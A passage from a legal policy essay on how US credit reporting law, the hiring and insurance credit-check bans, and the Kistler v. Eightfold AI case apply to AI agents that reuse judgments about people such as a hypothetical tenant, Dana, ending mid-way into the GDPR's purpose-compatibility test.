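The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, accepted that she had not applied for credit but held that this did not matter because the lenders had used her report to decide whether she qualified for a loan, which is a permitted purpose. The court said the Act "does not bar applying for credit by an improper means".

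Migliore's lawyers point out that the credit item is expressly subject to another part of the same section, which requires either the consumer's authorization or a firm offer if the consumer did not initiate the credit transaction. Two other federal appeals courts had held, in 2005 and 2010, that a business can rely on the credit item only if the consumer initiated the transaction. The Third Circuit did not discuss this requirement in its final opinion. A paragraph in its first opinion had contrasted the credit item with purposes that do require the consumer to initiate the transaction. After Migliore asked for a rehearing, the judges removed that paragraph as unnecessary to the decision and left the outcome unchanged, according to their order in *Migliore v. Vision Solar LLC* (2025).

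On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines review of FCRA credit report access decision* (2026). The refusal leaves the courts divided without endorsing the lower court's ruling, so the protection a person gets may depend on where they sue.

Migliore's lawyers have the better textual argument, because the court never explained why the requirement did not apply. But they go too far in warning that any company could now obtain anyone's report at any time. These lenders had an application that appeared genuine, and the court did not consider a lender with no application. Flitter and colleagues are more persuasive when they note that careful lenders were already safe, since the Act makes a company pay damages only for negligent or willful violations.

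An agent raises the same problem when it starts tasks on its own. It might assess Dana for a lease renewal before Dana has decided to stay, or for a job because a forged message says Dana has applied. If the rule is based only on what the agent was trying to do, both assessments have a permitted purpose. A stronger rule would let the agent use information about Dana only if there were evidence that Dana had made the request.

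### Written instructions

The item on written instructions helps someone who wants a financial adviser to see their credit history, but the Act doesn't say how specific the instructions must be. The CFPB was concerned that companies were claiming consent from disclosures buried in long terms and conditions.

The proposal would still have let people authorize a report for any reason, but they would have had to sign an authorization, separate from the fine print, that stated why the company wanted the report. It would also have tied consent to an identified product, service or use and limited how long that consent lasted.

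The property company could create a similar gap with a sentence in its tenant portal, such as "You agree that our assistant may use your information to improve our services." Dana can't easily refuse if the portal is the only way to request repairs. Dana also couldn't tell from that sentence that a repair request might affect a job application. Consent limited to one use would be clearer, but the company could still pressure a tenant or applicant who has little choice. The company would also need a rule for people who never use the portal, such as a partner Dana mentions in a message.

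### The objections and the withdrawal

CDIA (2025), the credit reporting industry's trade association, argued that the proposal did not fit the plain text of the Act and exceeded the CFPB's authority. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, condemned the proposal's withdrawal, arguing that data brokers expose people to fraud, endanger survivors of domestic violence and threaten national security.

CDIA's objection is stronger for some parts of the proposal than for others. The Act covers information "used or expected to be used or collected" for a listed purpose. The CFPB reasonably argued that "used" must mean something different from "expected to be used", so actual use should be enough even if the seller did not expect it. The automatic coverage of income and credit histories is harder to fit into a definition that depends on purpose. The CFPB answered that sellers generally expect someone in the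 market to use such information for lending, even if a particular buyer does not.

On May 15, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the proposal. It cited its changed policy aims, its ongoing revision of how it interprets the Act, and commenters' doubts about its legal authority, and said each reason was sufficient by itself. It did not find that the gaps were harmless. If it later decides a rule is necessary, it will have to propose a new one and seek comments again.

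States have some room to act because the FCRA generally overrides state laws only where they conflict with it or deal with certain reserved subjects. California's Delete Act lets residents send one request to all registered data brokers to delete their information, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. This reduces what brokers hold about people who make a request, but the law doesn't restrict the use of everyone else's information to a list of permitted purposes. It also exempts information that the FCRA already covers.

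### Three kinds of gap

The eight gaps fall into three groups:

| Where the gap is | Gap | What the 2024 proposal would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Uses the seller did not expect | Count actual use by anyone, and cover four kinds of financial data |
| Definitions | A company's own dealings and its affiliates | Leave the exclusions as they were |
| Definitions | Identifying details | Cover details collected for consumer reports |
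| Definitions | Data about groups | Cover some or all data without names, depending on the version |
| Definitions | Advertising without a transfer | Treat it as furnishing a report |
| List of purposes | Prescreened offers | Leave the rules as they were |
| List of purposes | Business needs and credit transactions | Clarify when a consumer has initiated a transaction, and rule out marketing |
| Consent | Written instructions | Require a separate, specific authorization |

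Gaps in the definitions do the most damage because they also remove the Act's other protections. Migliore lost her case, but the lenders' requests appeared on her credit reports, so she could find out who had obtained the reports. The Act also gives her the right to dispute errors in them. Dana has neither protection when a recruiter's agent uses the company's own rent records, because those records are not a consumer report under the Act.

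A company that writes a purpose rule for its agent could repeat this mistake. A rule that covers only entries marked as inferences would not apply if the agent stored "in financial trouble" as a note or a preference, or used that judgment to answer a question without storing it. This would be true even if the rule's list of permitted purposes were short and strict.

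## What happens when a law bars a judgment from one domain being used in another?

When a law keeps a judgment out of an unrelated decision, decision-makers turn to other information, and some of the people lawmakers wanted to protect do not benefit. The best evidence comes from US states that stopped most employers from checking applicants' credit. After these bans, people in financial trouble found jobs faster, but Black applicants as a group appear to have done worse. Total employment barely changed.

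The states had to act because the FCRA allows the practice. Its list of permissible purposes includes insurance and employment as well as credit, so a record of unpaid debts can raise someone's car insurance premium or keep them out of a job. Whether that is justified depends partly on whether the record predicts anything about driving or work.

### Credit history and car insurance

Insurers use credit histories to calculate credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims instead of missed payments. They began in the mid-1990s, and within about a decade every major US car insurer used such scores. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study Congress ordered, examined policies from five insurers that together held 27% of the market.

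The FTC divided drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring group as on the highest-scoring one. After the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. The difference arose mostly because drivers with low scores filed more claims, rather than larger ones.

The scores are much weaker evidence about any one driver. Even the lowest-scoring group filed only about 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so the vast majority of these drivers filed none in a given year.

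Nobody has established why the scores predict claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful on the road. Drivers under financial stress may be less attentive, or may claim for small dents that others would pay for themselves. They may also drive more miles or spend less on repairs. The FTC could test only the explanation about repairs. If poor maintenance were the main cause, the gap between low and high scorers should nearly disappear for newer cars, but the ratio between the two groups was 1.68 for the newest cars and 1.81 for the oldest.

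The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other groups objected that if insurers don't have to explain a connection, they could price policies by hair colour. Hair colour would have to predict claims, as credit scores do. But the objection has some merit, because without an explanation it is hard to know when a correlation will stop holding. In a separate claims database, the FTC found that the link between scores and collision claims became much flatter in the six months after the main study period. This may mean the scores become less predictive as they age.

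Scores also shift costs between racial groups. The FTC used predicted claims as a stand-in for premiums:

| Group | Where the group's median score falls among all drivers | Change in predicted claims when insurers use scores |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd percentile | +10% |
| Hispanics | 32nd percentile | +4.2% |
| Asians | 52nd percentile | −4.9% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th percentile | −1.6% |

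To test whether scores produced these differences just by acting as a proxy for race, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model. The increase for African Americans fell from 10% to 8.9%, and the increase for Hispanics from 4.2% to 3.5%. The proxy effect therefore accounts for about a ninth of the first increase and a sixth of the second. Scores also predicted claims within each minority group. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well but had smaller racial gaps.

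Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) argues that it is unfair to charge drivers with spotless records more because of their credit. The FTC's results don't refute this objection, because a score that is accurate for a group can still be wrong about a careful driver in it. But a ban makes other drivers pay more, because it reverses the effects of using scores. The FTC estimated that using scores would lower the predicted costs of 59% of drivers, typically by 13%, and raise those of 41%, typically by 16%.

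There is little good evidence on what happens when states ban the use of credit information in insurance. In 2006 a Hawaii statute banned it in car insurance, and California and Massachusetts effectively did so through rate regulation. The FTC compared states where insurers did and did not use credit scores, and found no clear effect on how many drivers had to buy insurance from state-run programmes for people private insurers refuse. It also found signs that the scores may have led more drivers to go uninsured, but most of that change came before scores affected many premiums, and the comparison relied on only four states.

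Most states chose a middle course. Twenty-seven had laws that followed or closely resembled a model law. Under the model law, insurers can't use credit as the only reason to refuse a policy or raise a rate, and they must recalculate the premium if a credit report turns out to be wrong. Oregon let insurers consider credit history for new customers, but didn't let them use it to cancel existing customers' policies or raise their rates.

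### Does credit history predict how someone will work?

The case for using credit history is weaker in hiring, where studies of employees have found little evidence that it is useful. Demos, an advocacy group that opposes employer credit checks, notes that credit reports were not designed for screening job applicants. That alone doesn't make them useless, since they weren't designed for car insurance either.

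*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) summarizes four studies of credit history and job performance. One found that the parts of a credit report related to character did not predict wage growth, which it used as a measure of performance. Another found no correlation between past bankruptcy and how long people stayed in a job. The other two, which studied staff at particular firms, found little correlation between credit data and performance.

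These studies could miss rare but costly events such as embezzlement. In interviews, 57 hiring managers gave reasons for the checks that included preventing theft, avoiding lawsuits for negligent hiring and judging applicants' honesty. An employer hiring someone to handle cash therefore has a better argument for the checks than one hiring a gardener, but there is still little evidence for it.

### What followed the hiring bans

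Washington passed the first state ban on employer credit checks in 2007. New York's took effect in April 2026, and FordHarrison's *New York Employers Beware Credit Checks Are Being Banned Statewide* (2026) lists ten other states with similar laws. All the bans researchers have studied exempt some jobs, often in finance and management.

*No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) used Equifax figures to estimate that under the earlier bans, employers' credit checks fell by 7% to 11% relative to other states. That is a small drop for a practice that had become illegal for many jobs, though exemptions and poor data may partly explain why it wasn't larger.

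They then looked at employment in census tracts, which are small areas roughly the size of a neighbourhood. They could not simply compare states before and after a ban, because a state's economy might have been improving anyway. Their main model was, in words:

log employment = tract effect + state-year effect + credit-group-year effect + β × (low-score tract × ban in force) + error

The tract effect removes lasting differences between neighbourhoods. The state-year effect removes anything that happened to a whole state in a given year, and the credit-group-year effect removes anything that happened to low-score tracts nationwide. β is the remaining extra change in low-score tracts once their state had a ban.

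Employment rose by about 1.9% to 3.3% in tracts with an average credit score below 620, or roughly 35 jobs in a typical tract. Clifford and Shoag also found gains when they compared the jobs that commuters from the same tract near a state border held in states with and without a ban. Employment in finance, which most bans exempt, did not change. A general recovery is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

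Employment rose in the lowest-score tracts, but it fell, relative to high-score areas, in tracts with average scores between 630 and 650. A later draft by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag put the gain in the lowest-score tracts higher, at 3.7% to 7.5%. The 2016 abstract described an increase in employment, but the abstract of the published version, *No more credit score* (2020), says the bans "shifted employment" to people in those tracts. The later wording is better because the evidence is of jobs moving between people, not of new jobs.

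A tract's average score also doesn't show who got the jobs. Friedberg and colleagues used a national survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013 and asked whether they had been unable to meet essential expenses. More than a quarter of the unemployed people in the survey said they had. Before the bans, 21.5% of job seekers who had been unable to meet these expenses found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of other job seekers in the same states. The bans raised this group's job-finding rate by about 28%, enough to close the gap, and its members found work about seven weeks sooner on average.

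Only people whose previous job was of a kind the bans covered saw the improvement, which is evidence that the bans caused it. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change for job seekers who weren't in financial trouble, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss spread over this larger group.

### Employers looked for other signals

A hiring manager who is barred from using credit checks still has to narrow down hundreds of applications. In MPR News' *Credit check bans could increase racial disparities* (2016), Shoag said of screening methods, "If you take one away, they'll put more weight on the others."

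Clifford and Shoag studied 74 million online job advertisements. They found that after a ban on employer credit checks, the share of advertisements asking for a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, in cities with low average credit scores. The average experience required in those cities rose by about three months, or roughly a quarter.

Such a change can hurt a group with poor average credit, even though the ban removes a check on which that group does badly. Clifford and Shoag explain this with a simple model. An employer estimates an applicant's quality from the average of the applicant's group, μ, and the applicant's own credit signal, y:

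expected quality = [γ² / (σ² + γ²)] · μ + [σ² / (σ² + γ²)] · y

Here σ is how much quality varies within the group and γ is how noisy the signal is. The noisier the signal, the more the employer relies on the group average.

Suppose σ and γ are equal, so the signal and the group average each count for half, and the employer hires anyone whose expected quality is above 50. Group A averages 55 and group B averages 45. An applicant from group B with a signal of 60 has an expected quality of 52.5 and gets the job. An applicant from group A with a signal of 40 has an expected quality of 47.5 and doesn't. If the law removes the signal, the employer has only the averages, so it hires the applicant from group A and rejects the applicant from group B, who can no longer show a good record.

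The model is extreme, since real employers have other information and US law forbids them to judge applicants by the average of their race. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) examine a more realistic version in which employers still have interviews and other tools. They estimate that the bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points and increased involuntary separations, such as layoffs and dismissals, among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. They attribute this to the other tools being less precise for Black applicants, with about 60% more noise than for white applicants. Removing a signal harms the people for whom it was most precise compared with the alternatives, even if their average credit is worse.

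An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, used a national population survey and unemployment insurance records. It compared jobs that the bans covered with jobs they didn't. Using different data, Clifford and Shoag similarly found that a ban raised Black unemployment by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups in the same state.

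### Why the results seem to conflict

The findings about distressed job seekers and Black job seekers can both be right. A Black applicant with unpaid debts may gain from a ban while one with good credit loses, and the average effect on Black applicants depends on which effect is larger. Friedberg and colleagues could not test this well because their survey included few Black job seekers in states with bans.

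The two studies also reached different results on how well new hires fitted their jobs, though they again looked at different groups. Friedberg and colleagues found that distressed workers hired under a ban stayed longer and lost their jobs less often in the first year, while Bartik and Nelson found more separations among Black new hires. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that distressed workers got into more stable jobs that had been closed to them.

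Evidence on vacancies is less favourable to the bans. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022) reports that vacancies fell more in counties where many residents had poor credit, and less in occupations where employers could rely on other common signals. This suggests that employers valued credit reports, but they could have done so even if the reports were poor predictors.

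*Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that when bankruptcy records dropped off Americans' credit reports, their credit scores and borrowing rose, but their employment and earnings did not. This appears to contradict all of the studies above, but removing one old bankruptcy is a much smaller change than a ban. Most former bankrupts still have other negative records on their reports, and in a 2012 survey employers said that debts in collection matter more to them than bankruptcies. A ban also hides everyone's report at once, which forces employers to change how they hire.

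The bans' effects may also depend on the economy. Friedberg and colleagues studied a period of high unemployment, when employers could be choosy. New York's ban is too recent for any of these studies to cover.

### Medical debts

The FCRA has stricter limits for medical information. Under section 1681b(g) of the U.S. Code, an agency generally can't include it in a report for credit, insurance or employment without the person's consent, and lenders generally can't use it to decide who qualifies for a loan. But an agency can report a medical debt if it uses codes that don't reveal the provider or the treatment, or let a reader infer either one. A report can therefore show a lender how much Dana owes a clinic, but not that it is a cancer clinic.

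The property company's agent failed to make this kind of separation when it stored "in financial trouble and unwell" as one judgment. Even with this separation, illness can still affect credit, since people often owe medical debts because they were ill.

In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule that would have removed most medical debt from credit reports and stopped most lenders from considering it. Two trade associations sued immediately in *Cornerstone Credit Union League v. CFPB*. The CFPB's new leadership stopped defending the rule and joined the associations in asking the court to cancel it, as Kuehn and colleagues recount. The federal court in Texas canceled the rule in July 2025, holding that the Fair Credit Reporting Act expressly allows credit reporting agencies to report coded medical debts and lenders to use them. The court said the CFPB could allow more uses of medical information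 than the Act does, but could not forbid those the Act permits.

The court ruled on who may prohibit using information for a particular purpose, and did not decide whether lenders should use medical debts. Because the court cancelled the rule within about six months, there is also no evidence of what lenders would have relied on instead.

### Accuracy, fairness and what people choose to reveal

Supporters of using information across domains have two good arguments. If a judgment is accurate, ignoring it makes someone else bear the cost. Careful drivers, for example, pay more when insurers can't identify risky ones. And if decision-makers replace the judgment with something worse, the change may hurt people who already have trouble proving their worth. The hiring bans suggest that lawmakers should ask what employers will use instead.

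Even an accurate judgment can be unfair to use, because it can make a setback worse. *Employer Credit Checks* (Corbae and Glover, 2024) models a poverty trap in which an unemployed person with bad credit struggles to find a job, and can't repair their credit without one. The trap arises even though the model assumes that highly productive workers are less likely to default, which makes credit informative. The studies of employees give that assumption little support, so the trap is harder to defend.

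People may also withhold information if they expect it to be used against them in another domain. If tenants learn that asking for a payment plan can hurt a later job application, some will not ask until they are badly behind. The company then has less of the information it needs as a landlord, even for judging who can pay the rent. The credit studies could not have detected this effect, because lenders report late payments whether or not borrowers want them to. An agent's memory depends much more on what people choose to say, so the risk that they withhold information is probably greater.

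The main argument against the hiring bans is also weaker in Dana's case. An employer can run a credit check on every applicant, so an employer that loses this tool has to find a substitute. The property company has judgments only about applicants who are also its tenants. If it stops using them in hiring, it can assess Dana the same way it assesses everyone else.

A tenant with a perfect payment record might still want the recruiter to see it, just as some Black applicants benefit from showing good credit. The company could let applicants volunteer their rent history. But if most tenants with good records did so, the recruiter might treat Dana's silence as evidence of late payments.

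## Does credit reporting law cover AI agents and the companies that supply them?

The FCRA probably covers a company whose AI agent scores people for many clients, at least if the agent uses data from outside each client. It probably also covers a memory that unrelated companies share. It probably doesn't cover a company's own agent working from the company's own records, or a personal assistant that sends what its user asks it to send. These conclusions rest on the Act's definitions, which no court appears to have applied to AI agents. The closest case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns scores for job applicants and was still undecided in October 2026.

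### The case against Eightfold

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in a California state court. Their lawyers argue in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency.

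Bhaumik applied for a job at Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". Neither got an interview or a chance to see and correct what Eightfold had supplied about them.

The scores run from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Relying largely on Eightfold's own publications, Sagafi and colleagues describe how the software produces them:

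1. A language model compares the applicant's profile with the job description. It can find that two jobs need similar abilities even if the titles and industries differ.
2. The software calculates further features, such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, their resemblance to people who have done the job well, and the likelihood that they would join such a company.
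3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into one prediction, which employers can use to rank applicants.

Several of these features are inferences. The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the software labels applicants "team player" or "introvert". The applicants' lawyers also allege that Eightfold keeps people's data and can use it later to assess them for other jobs.

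According to the National Law Review, the applicants don't have to prove that a score was wrong or biased. They allege that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting the certifications that the Act requires from employers, including a promise to show applicants the report before rejecting them. They argue that Eightfold had no permissible purpose without those certifications.

The complaint makes a stronger case about how the software works than about what it did with these two people's data. The lawyers allege only "upon information and belief", meaning without claiming direct knowledge, that Eightfold gathered Kistler's and Bhaumik's social media profiles, location data and web tracking data. Eightfold replies that its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide.

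Eightfold moved the case to federal court on March 2, according to AI CERTs. In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyzes information for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It filed its final brief in July. Mills (2026) still treated the question as open on October 1 in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

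At this stage the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Eightfold can't win the motion just by denying that it gathers outside data. If the judge lets the case continue, the ruling will mean only that Eightfold would be a consumer reporting agency if the applicants' account were correct.

### Who evaluates a person when software does the work?

An agency "assembles or evaluates" information on consumers to supply reports to third parties. In 1997 Capitol Federal Savings, a lender in Kansas, asked FTC staff how this applied to merging credit reports. It wanted to combine the reports of the three big credit bureaus into one and remove the duplicates. The staff's reply, reprinted in FindLaw's *FTC Staff Opinion Letter* (2008), distinguished two ways of doing this:

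- If an intermediary merged the reports and sent the lender the result, the intermediary would be a consumer reporting agency.
- If the lender bought a program and merged the reports on its own computers, neither the lender nor the software seller would be an agency. The lender would be using the result internally, and the seller "no longer has any connection at all to the information".

In the staff's view, therefore, whether the Act covered the same work depended on who did it. That view did not bind the Commission.

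The seller's exemption made sense for a program that a customer installed and ran without the seller's involvement. It makes less sense for a vendor that runs the software on its own servers, stores the applicants' data and keeps updating the model. That vendor still has a connection to the information, so it looks more like the intermediary.

The CFPB reached a similar conclusion in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (Circular 2024-06, October 2024). It advised enforcers to ask whether an employer was using a report to judge a worker, and whether the company that made the report had assembled or evaluated consumer information. Collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could count as assembling or evaluating it. In the CFPB's example, a developer whose app monitors drivers, and who sells the scores to their employers,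 could be a consumer reporting agency if the scores drew on public sources or data from other employers.

In a footnote, the CFPB argued that the 1997 advice no longer fit many kinds of software, because developers now often maintain a program or license it as a continuing service. It also declined to apply the *Zabriskie* ruling that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the court had relied on Fannie Mae's particular role in buying mortgages.

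The circular left unclear whether a vendor must use outside data to count as an agency. Its driving app example depends on outside data, but the footnote could cover any software that evaluates a worker to produce a report. On that broader reading, the seller of a payroll program that flags staff who are often late might be an agency. The narrower reading is easier to defend, because a vendor that processes only one employer's records is mostly returning that employer's own information.

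The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with most of its other guidance on the Act. The circular was never binding, so withdrawing it didn't change what the definitions mean. But the withdrawal could affect how much the applicants recover. They can collect the Act's fixed damages only for willful violations, and under *Safeco* a violation based on a reasonable misreading of the Act isn't willful.

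Sagafi and colleagues cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew or should have known the rules. However, the applications they describe in detail date from July and December 2025, after the circular's withdrawal. Eightfold can also point to the 1997 letter. The applicants might therefore prove that Eightfold is an agency and still recover little. People whom Eightfold scored while the circular was in force would have a better case.

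### Is the customer or the vendor in control?

Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, argues in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that a company that builds a tool isn't responsible for each report the tool generates. Polenberg proposes three questions for the court: who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system, including what data went in and how long the results were kept.

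These questions are useful, and they follow the reasoning of the 1997 letter. Polenberg is less convincing in arguing that AI software can't furnish reports because it only responds when someone activates it. Credit bureaus also supply reports when someone asks. A service called Employment Trac told employers about applicants' previous work, mainly in fast food. It gave the information by telephone, about one applicant at a time, and only when a subscriber asked, but FTC staff still concluded that it was a consumer reporting agency.

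A court might also conclude that the vendor acts for the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case over screening software, the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent in the legal sense, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). That finding helped the applicants suing Workday, but under the FCRA a vendor could use it to argue that it is part of the employer's own hiring process rather than a third-party source of reports.

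### What the LinkedIn ruling adds

LinkedIn once sold employers a "Reference Search", which found members who might have worked with a job candidate. Tracee Sweet and others sued LinkedIn, claiming that the search results were consumer reports. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the claims.

*Caveat Vendor*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, quotes two of the reasons. The first is that the information came only from LinkedIn's own dealings with its members, so it fell under the first-party exclusion. The second is that members had given LinkedIn their names and work histories "for the purpose of publication", so LinkedIn was not plausibly acting as an agency when it published them. Mondaq's *LinkedIn Reference Search Not Subject to Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes LinkedIn as a conduit for information that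 members chose to share.

The Eightfold case is in the same federal district as the LinkedIn case, although the judge doesn't have to follow the LinkedIn ruling. That ruling helps Eightfold to the extent that applicants submitted their own work histories. But an applicant who sends a CV has not asked anyone to publish a prediction of how well they will do. The CFPB also argued that the first-party exclusion doesn't cover reports with the kind of algorithmic scores it described, because these draw on more than the vendor's own dealings with the person.

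*LinkedIn's "Reference Search" Service Doesn't Violate Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of whether applying for jobs through LinkedIn leaves people with slightly less protection. If so, vendors would have a reason to put their own application form between applicants and employers, as Eightfold appears to do.

### Four arrangements compared with the definitions

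The Act regulates persons, including companies, so the question is always whether the company behind an agent is a consumer reporting agency.

"In financial trouble and unwell" easily meets the test for subject matter, so coverage depends mainly on who assembles or evaluates the information and whether a third party receives a report:

| Arrangement | Who assembles or evaluates? | Does a third party receive a report? | Is it covered? |
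|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent uses the company's own records | The company | No | Probably not |
| A vendor's agent scores people for many clients | Probably the vendor | Probably | Probably, if it uses data from outside the client; otherwise unsettled |
| A personal assistant passes on its user's profile | Perhaps the provider | Yes, at the user's request | Probably not, but unsettled if the assistant adds its own judgments |
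| Several companies' agents share a memory | Whoever runs the memory | Yes | Probably, if someone runs it as a service; otherwise unsettled |

### A company's own agent

The property company's agent assembles and evaluates information about Dana, and the company uses the result to make a hiring decision. Because nobody outside the company receives a report, the company is not an agency, even without the first-party exclusion. The 1997 letter supports this conclusion, since the lender was not an agency even though it combined information from three credit bureaus.

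The Act can still apply to information the agent took from a report. FTC staff told the lender that if it refused someone a loan because of the merged report, it still had to name every bureau whose information had contributed to the decision.

Suppose the agent based its conclusion that Dana was in financial trouble partly on the screening report the company had ordered for the lease. If the company then rejects Dana for a job because of that conclusion, it probably owes Dana an adverse action notice, because the duty applies to decisions based even partly on information in a report. Dana could also argue that the company used the report for a purpose it had not certified, though it is less clear whether using a conclusion drawn from a report counts as using the report itself. Either way, the company can't comply unless it knows which sources led to each judgment.

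### A vendor's agent that serves many clients

Now suppose the property company pays a vendor whose agent scores applicants for 300 landlords and employers. The vendor charges fees, does this regularly and sells the scores for decisions the Act lists. The intent test that protected Thomson Reuters would not help it, because it wants its customers to use the scores for hiring. The remaining dispute is whether the vendor or the client evaluates the applicants, and the answer may depend on how the vendor has built the service:

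- If the agent combines a client's records with public data or other clients' data, the vendor is probably an agency.
- If the agent runs on the vendor's servers but uses only the client's records and the applicant's own form, the question is unsettled. The law firm ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat such a system much like an employer's internal scoring tool.
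- If the client runs the software alone and the vendor never sees the data, the 1997 letter indicates that the vendor is not an agency.

The middle case is difficult partly because the definition covers assembling *or* evaluating. An applicant could argue that a vendor evaluates them when its model scores them, wherever the data came from. The vendor would answer that the client did the evaluating and the vendor only supplied the tool.

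A prediction that someone will succeed in a job bears on their personal characteristics, so a vendor would have a weak argument if it also claimed that its score describes a match and not a person. Eightfold calls its score the match between a candidate and a job's requirements, and "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". But FTC staff thought that even the plain work histories supplied by Employment Trac fell under the Act.

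Vendors that want to stay outside the Act have a reason to keep each client's data separate. That would help Dana, because a judgment formed for one landlord would not reach another, but it would not stop the property company from using its own judgments about tenants when hiring.

### A personal assistant that passes on a profile

Dana's own assistant might send a landlord a summary of Dana's income and rental history. The landlord is a third party and will use the summary to decide whether to rent to Dana. The assistant's provider may charge Dana a subscription, and the definition doesn't specify who has to pay the fees.

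The provider's best defence is that its purpose is to carry out Dana's instructions, not to supply landlords with reports. If Dana chose the facts and told the assistant to send them, the provider resembles LinkedIn in its role as a conduit, and the Act probably doesn't apply.

The defence is weaker if the assistant adds its own judgment about Dana, such as "reliable, but anxious about money". Dana did not supply that judgment and may not know about it. The first-party exclusion may not help either, because it covers only information from the provider's own dealings with Dana. An assistant that reads Dana's email and bank statements also has information from other people and companies. No court appears to have decided such a case.

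A provider that charged landlords for access to its users' profiles would probably be an agency. Dana's written permission would give it a permissible purpose, but it would still have to ensure accuracy and investigate disputes.

### A memory that several companies share

Suppose the property company, a lender and a retailer let their agents read from and write to one memory, so that each company can learn from the others' experience with the same people. If a separate business runs the memory for a fee, it assembles information on consumers and supplies it to third parties. Employment Trac did something similar by telephone. If members use the memory to decide on loans, leases or jobs, its operator is probably a consumer reporting agency. Running it as a nonprofit cooperative would not avoid the Act, because the definition of an agency includes cooperatives.

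The companies might instead connect their agents directly, with no operator. The first-party exclusion covers a company that shares only information from its own dealings with Dana. The company may lose that protection when its agent passes on information from the lender, or a judgment that combines both companies' records. It would then matter whether the company did this regularly and whether membership dues or an exchange of data counted as payment. These questions are unsettled. If the companies had the same owner, the Act's exceptions for affiliates could cover much of the sharing.

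If credit reporting law covers the shared memory, the lender or property company must certify its purpose before its agent reads anything, and Dana can find out who obtained the information. An agent that can search the memory freely would not meet these requirements. Dana would therefore have more protection when a judgment passes between unrelated companies than when one company's leasing office passes it to that company's recruiters.

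### Should judges or legislators extend the Act?

Sagafi and colleagues argue that the Act has no exemption for AI and that Congress expected technology to change. In the 1970 debates, a supporter of the bill warned that computerized data banks could reduce a person's character to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine" and make the person unemployable. The definition of a consumer report covers any communication of any information, in any form. ZwillGen notes that courts have long accepted that opinions and predictions about people can be consumer reports.

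Eightfold and Polenberg answer that Congress was regulating businesses that compile and sell files on people, and that courts should not treat software makers as such businesses. Eightfold called the Act a lasting solution to "a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Polenberg would leave new duties to legislators, who can write rules suited to modern systems.

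This position has some force because a single ruling could change hiring across the country without any legislature having weighed the burdens. If a court held that AI hiring platforms were agencies, vendors would need procedures for accuracy and disputes, and employers would have to get applicants' permission and show them their scores before rejecting them. ZwillGen observes that no state law on AI in employment imposes nearly as many duties.

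The Act's age does little to settle whether it covers Eightfold, which itself accepts that the Act regulates agencies "regardless of the technology they use". The two sides mainly disagree about who is doing the evaluating, which is an ordinary question for a court. If Eightfold does combine employers' records with outside data and sell the resulting scores, the applicants have the better reading of the text, and Congress would not need to pass a new law for the Act to apply.

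Polenberg's argument is much stronger for a company's own agent. A court that applied the Act to the property company's internal judgments about Dana would have to ignore the requirement that an agency supply reports to third parties. Protecting Dana in that case would take a different law.

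## How do European and US state privacy laws limit the reuse of inferences?

If the property company were in the European Union, it would probably break the law by using its agent's judgment about Dana in hiring, even though the judgment came entirely from its own records. Unlike the FCRA, the GDPR covers those records, and it generally treats judgments about people as personal data. However, the company sets its own purposes and is the first to assess whether a new use fits them. California and Colorado have similar tests that protect fewer people or fewer kinds of information.

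### A stated purpose and a compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose is therefore not automatically unlawful. Unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) has the company consider several factors, which the table applies to Dana:

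| Factor | Lease renewal | Job application |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both concern the tenancy | None |
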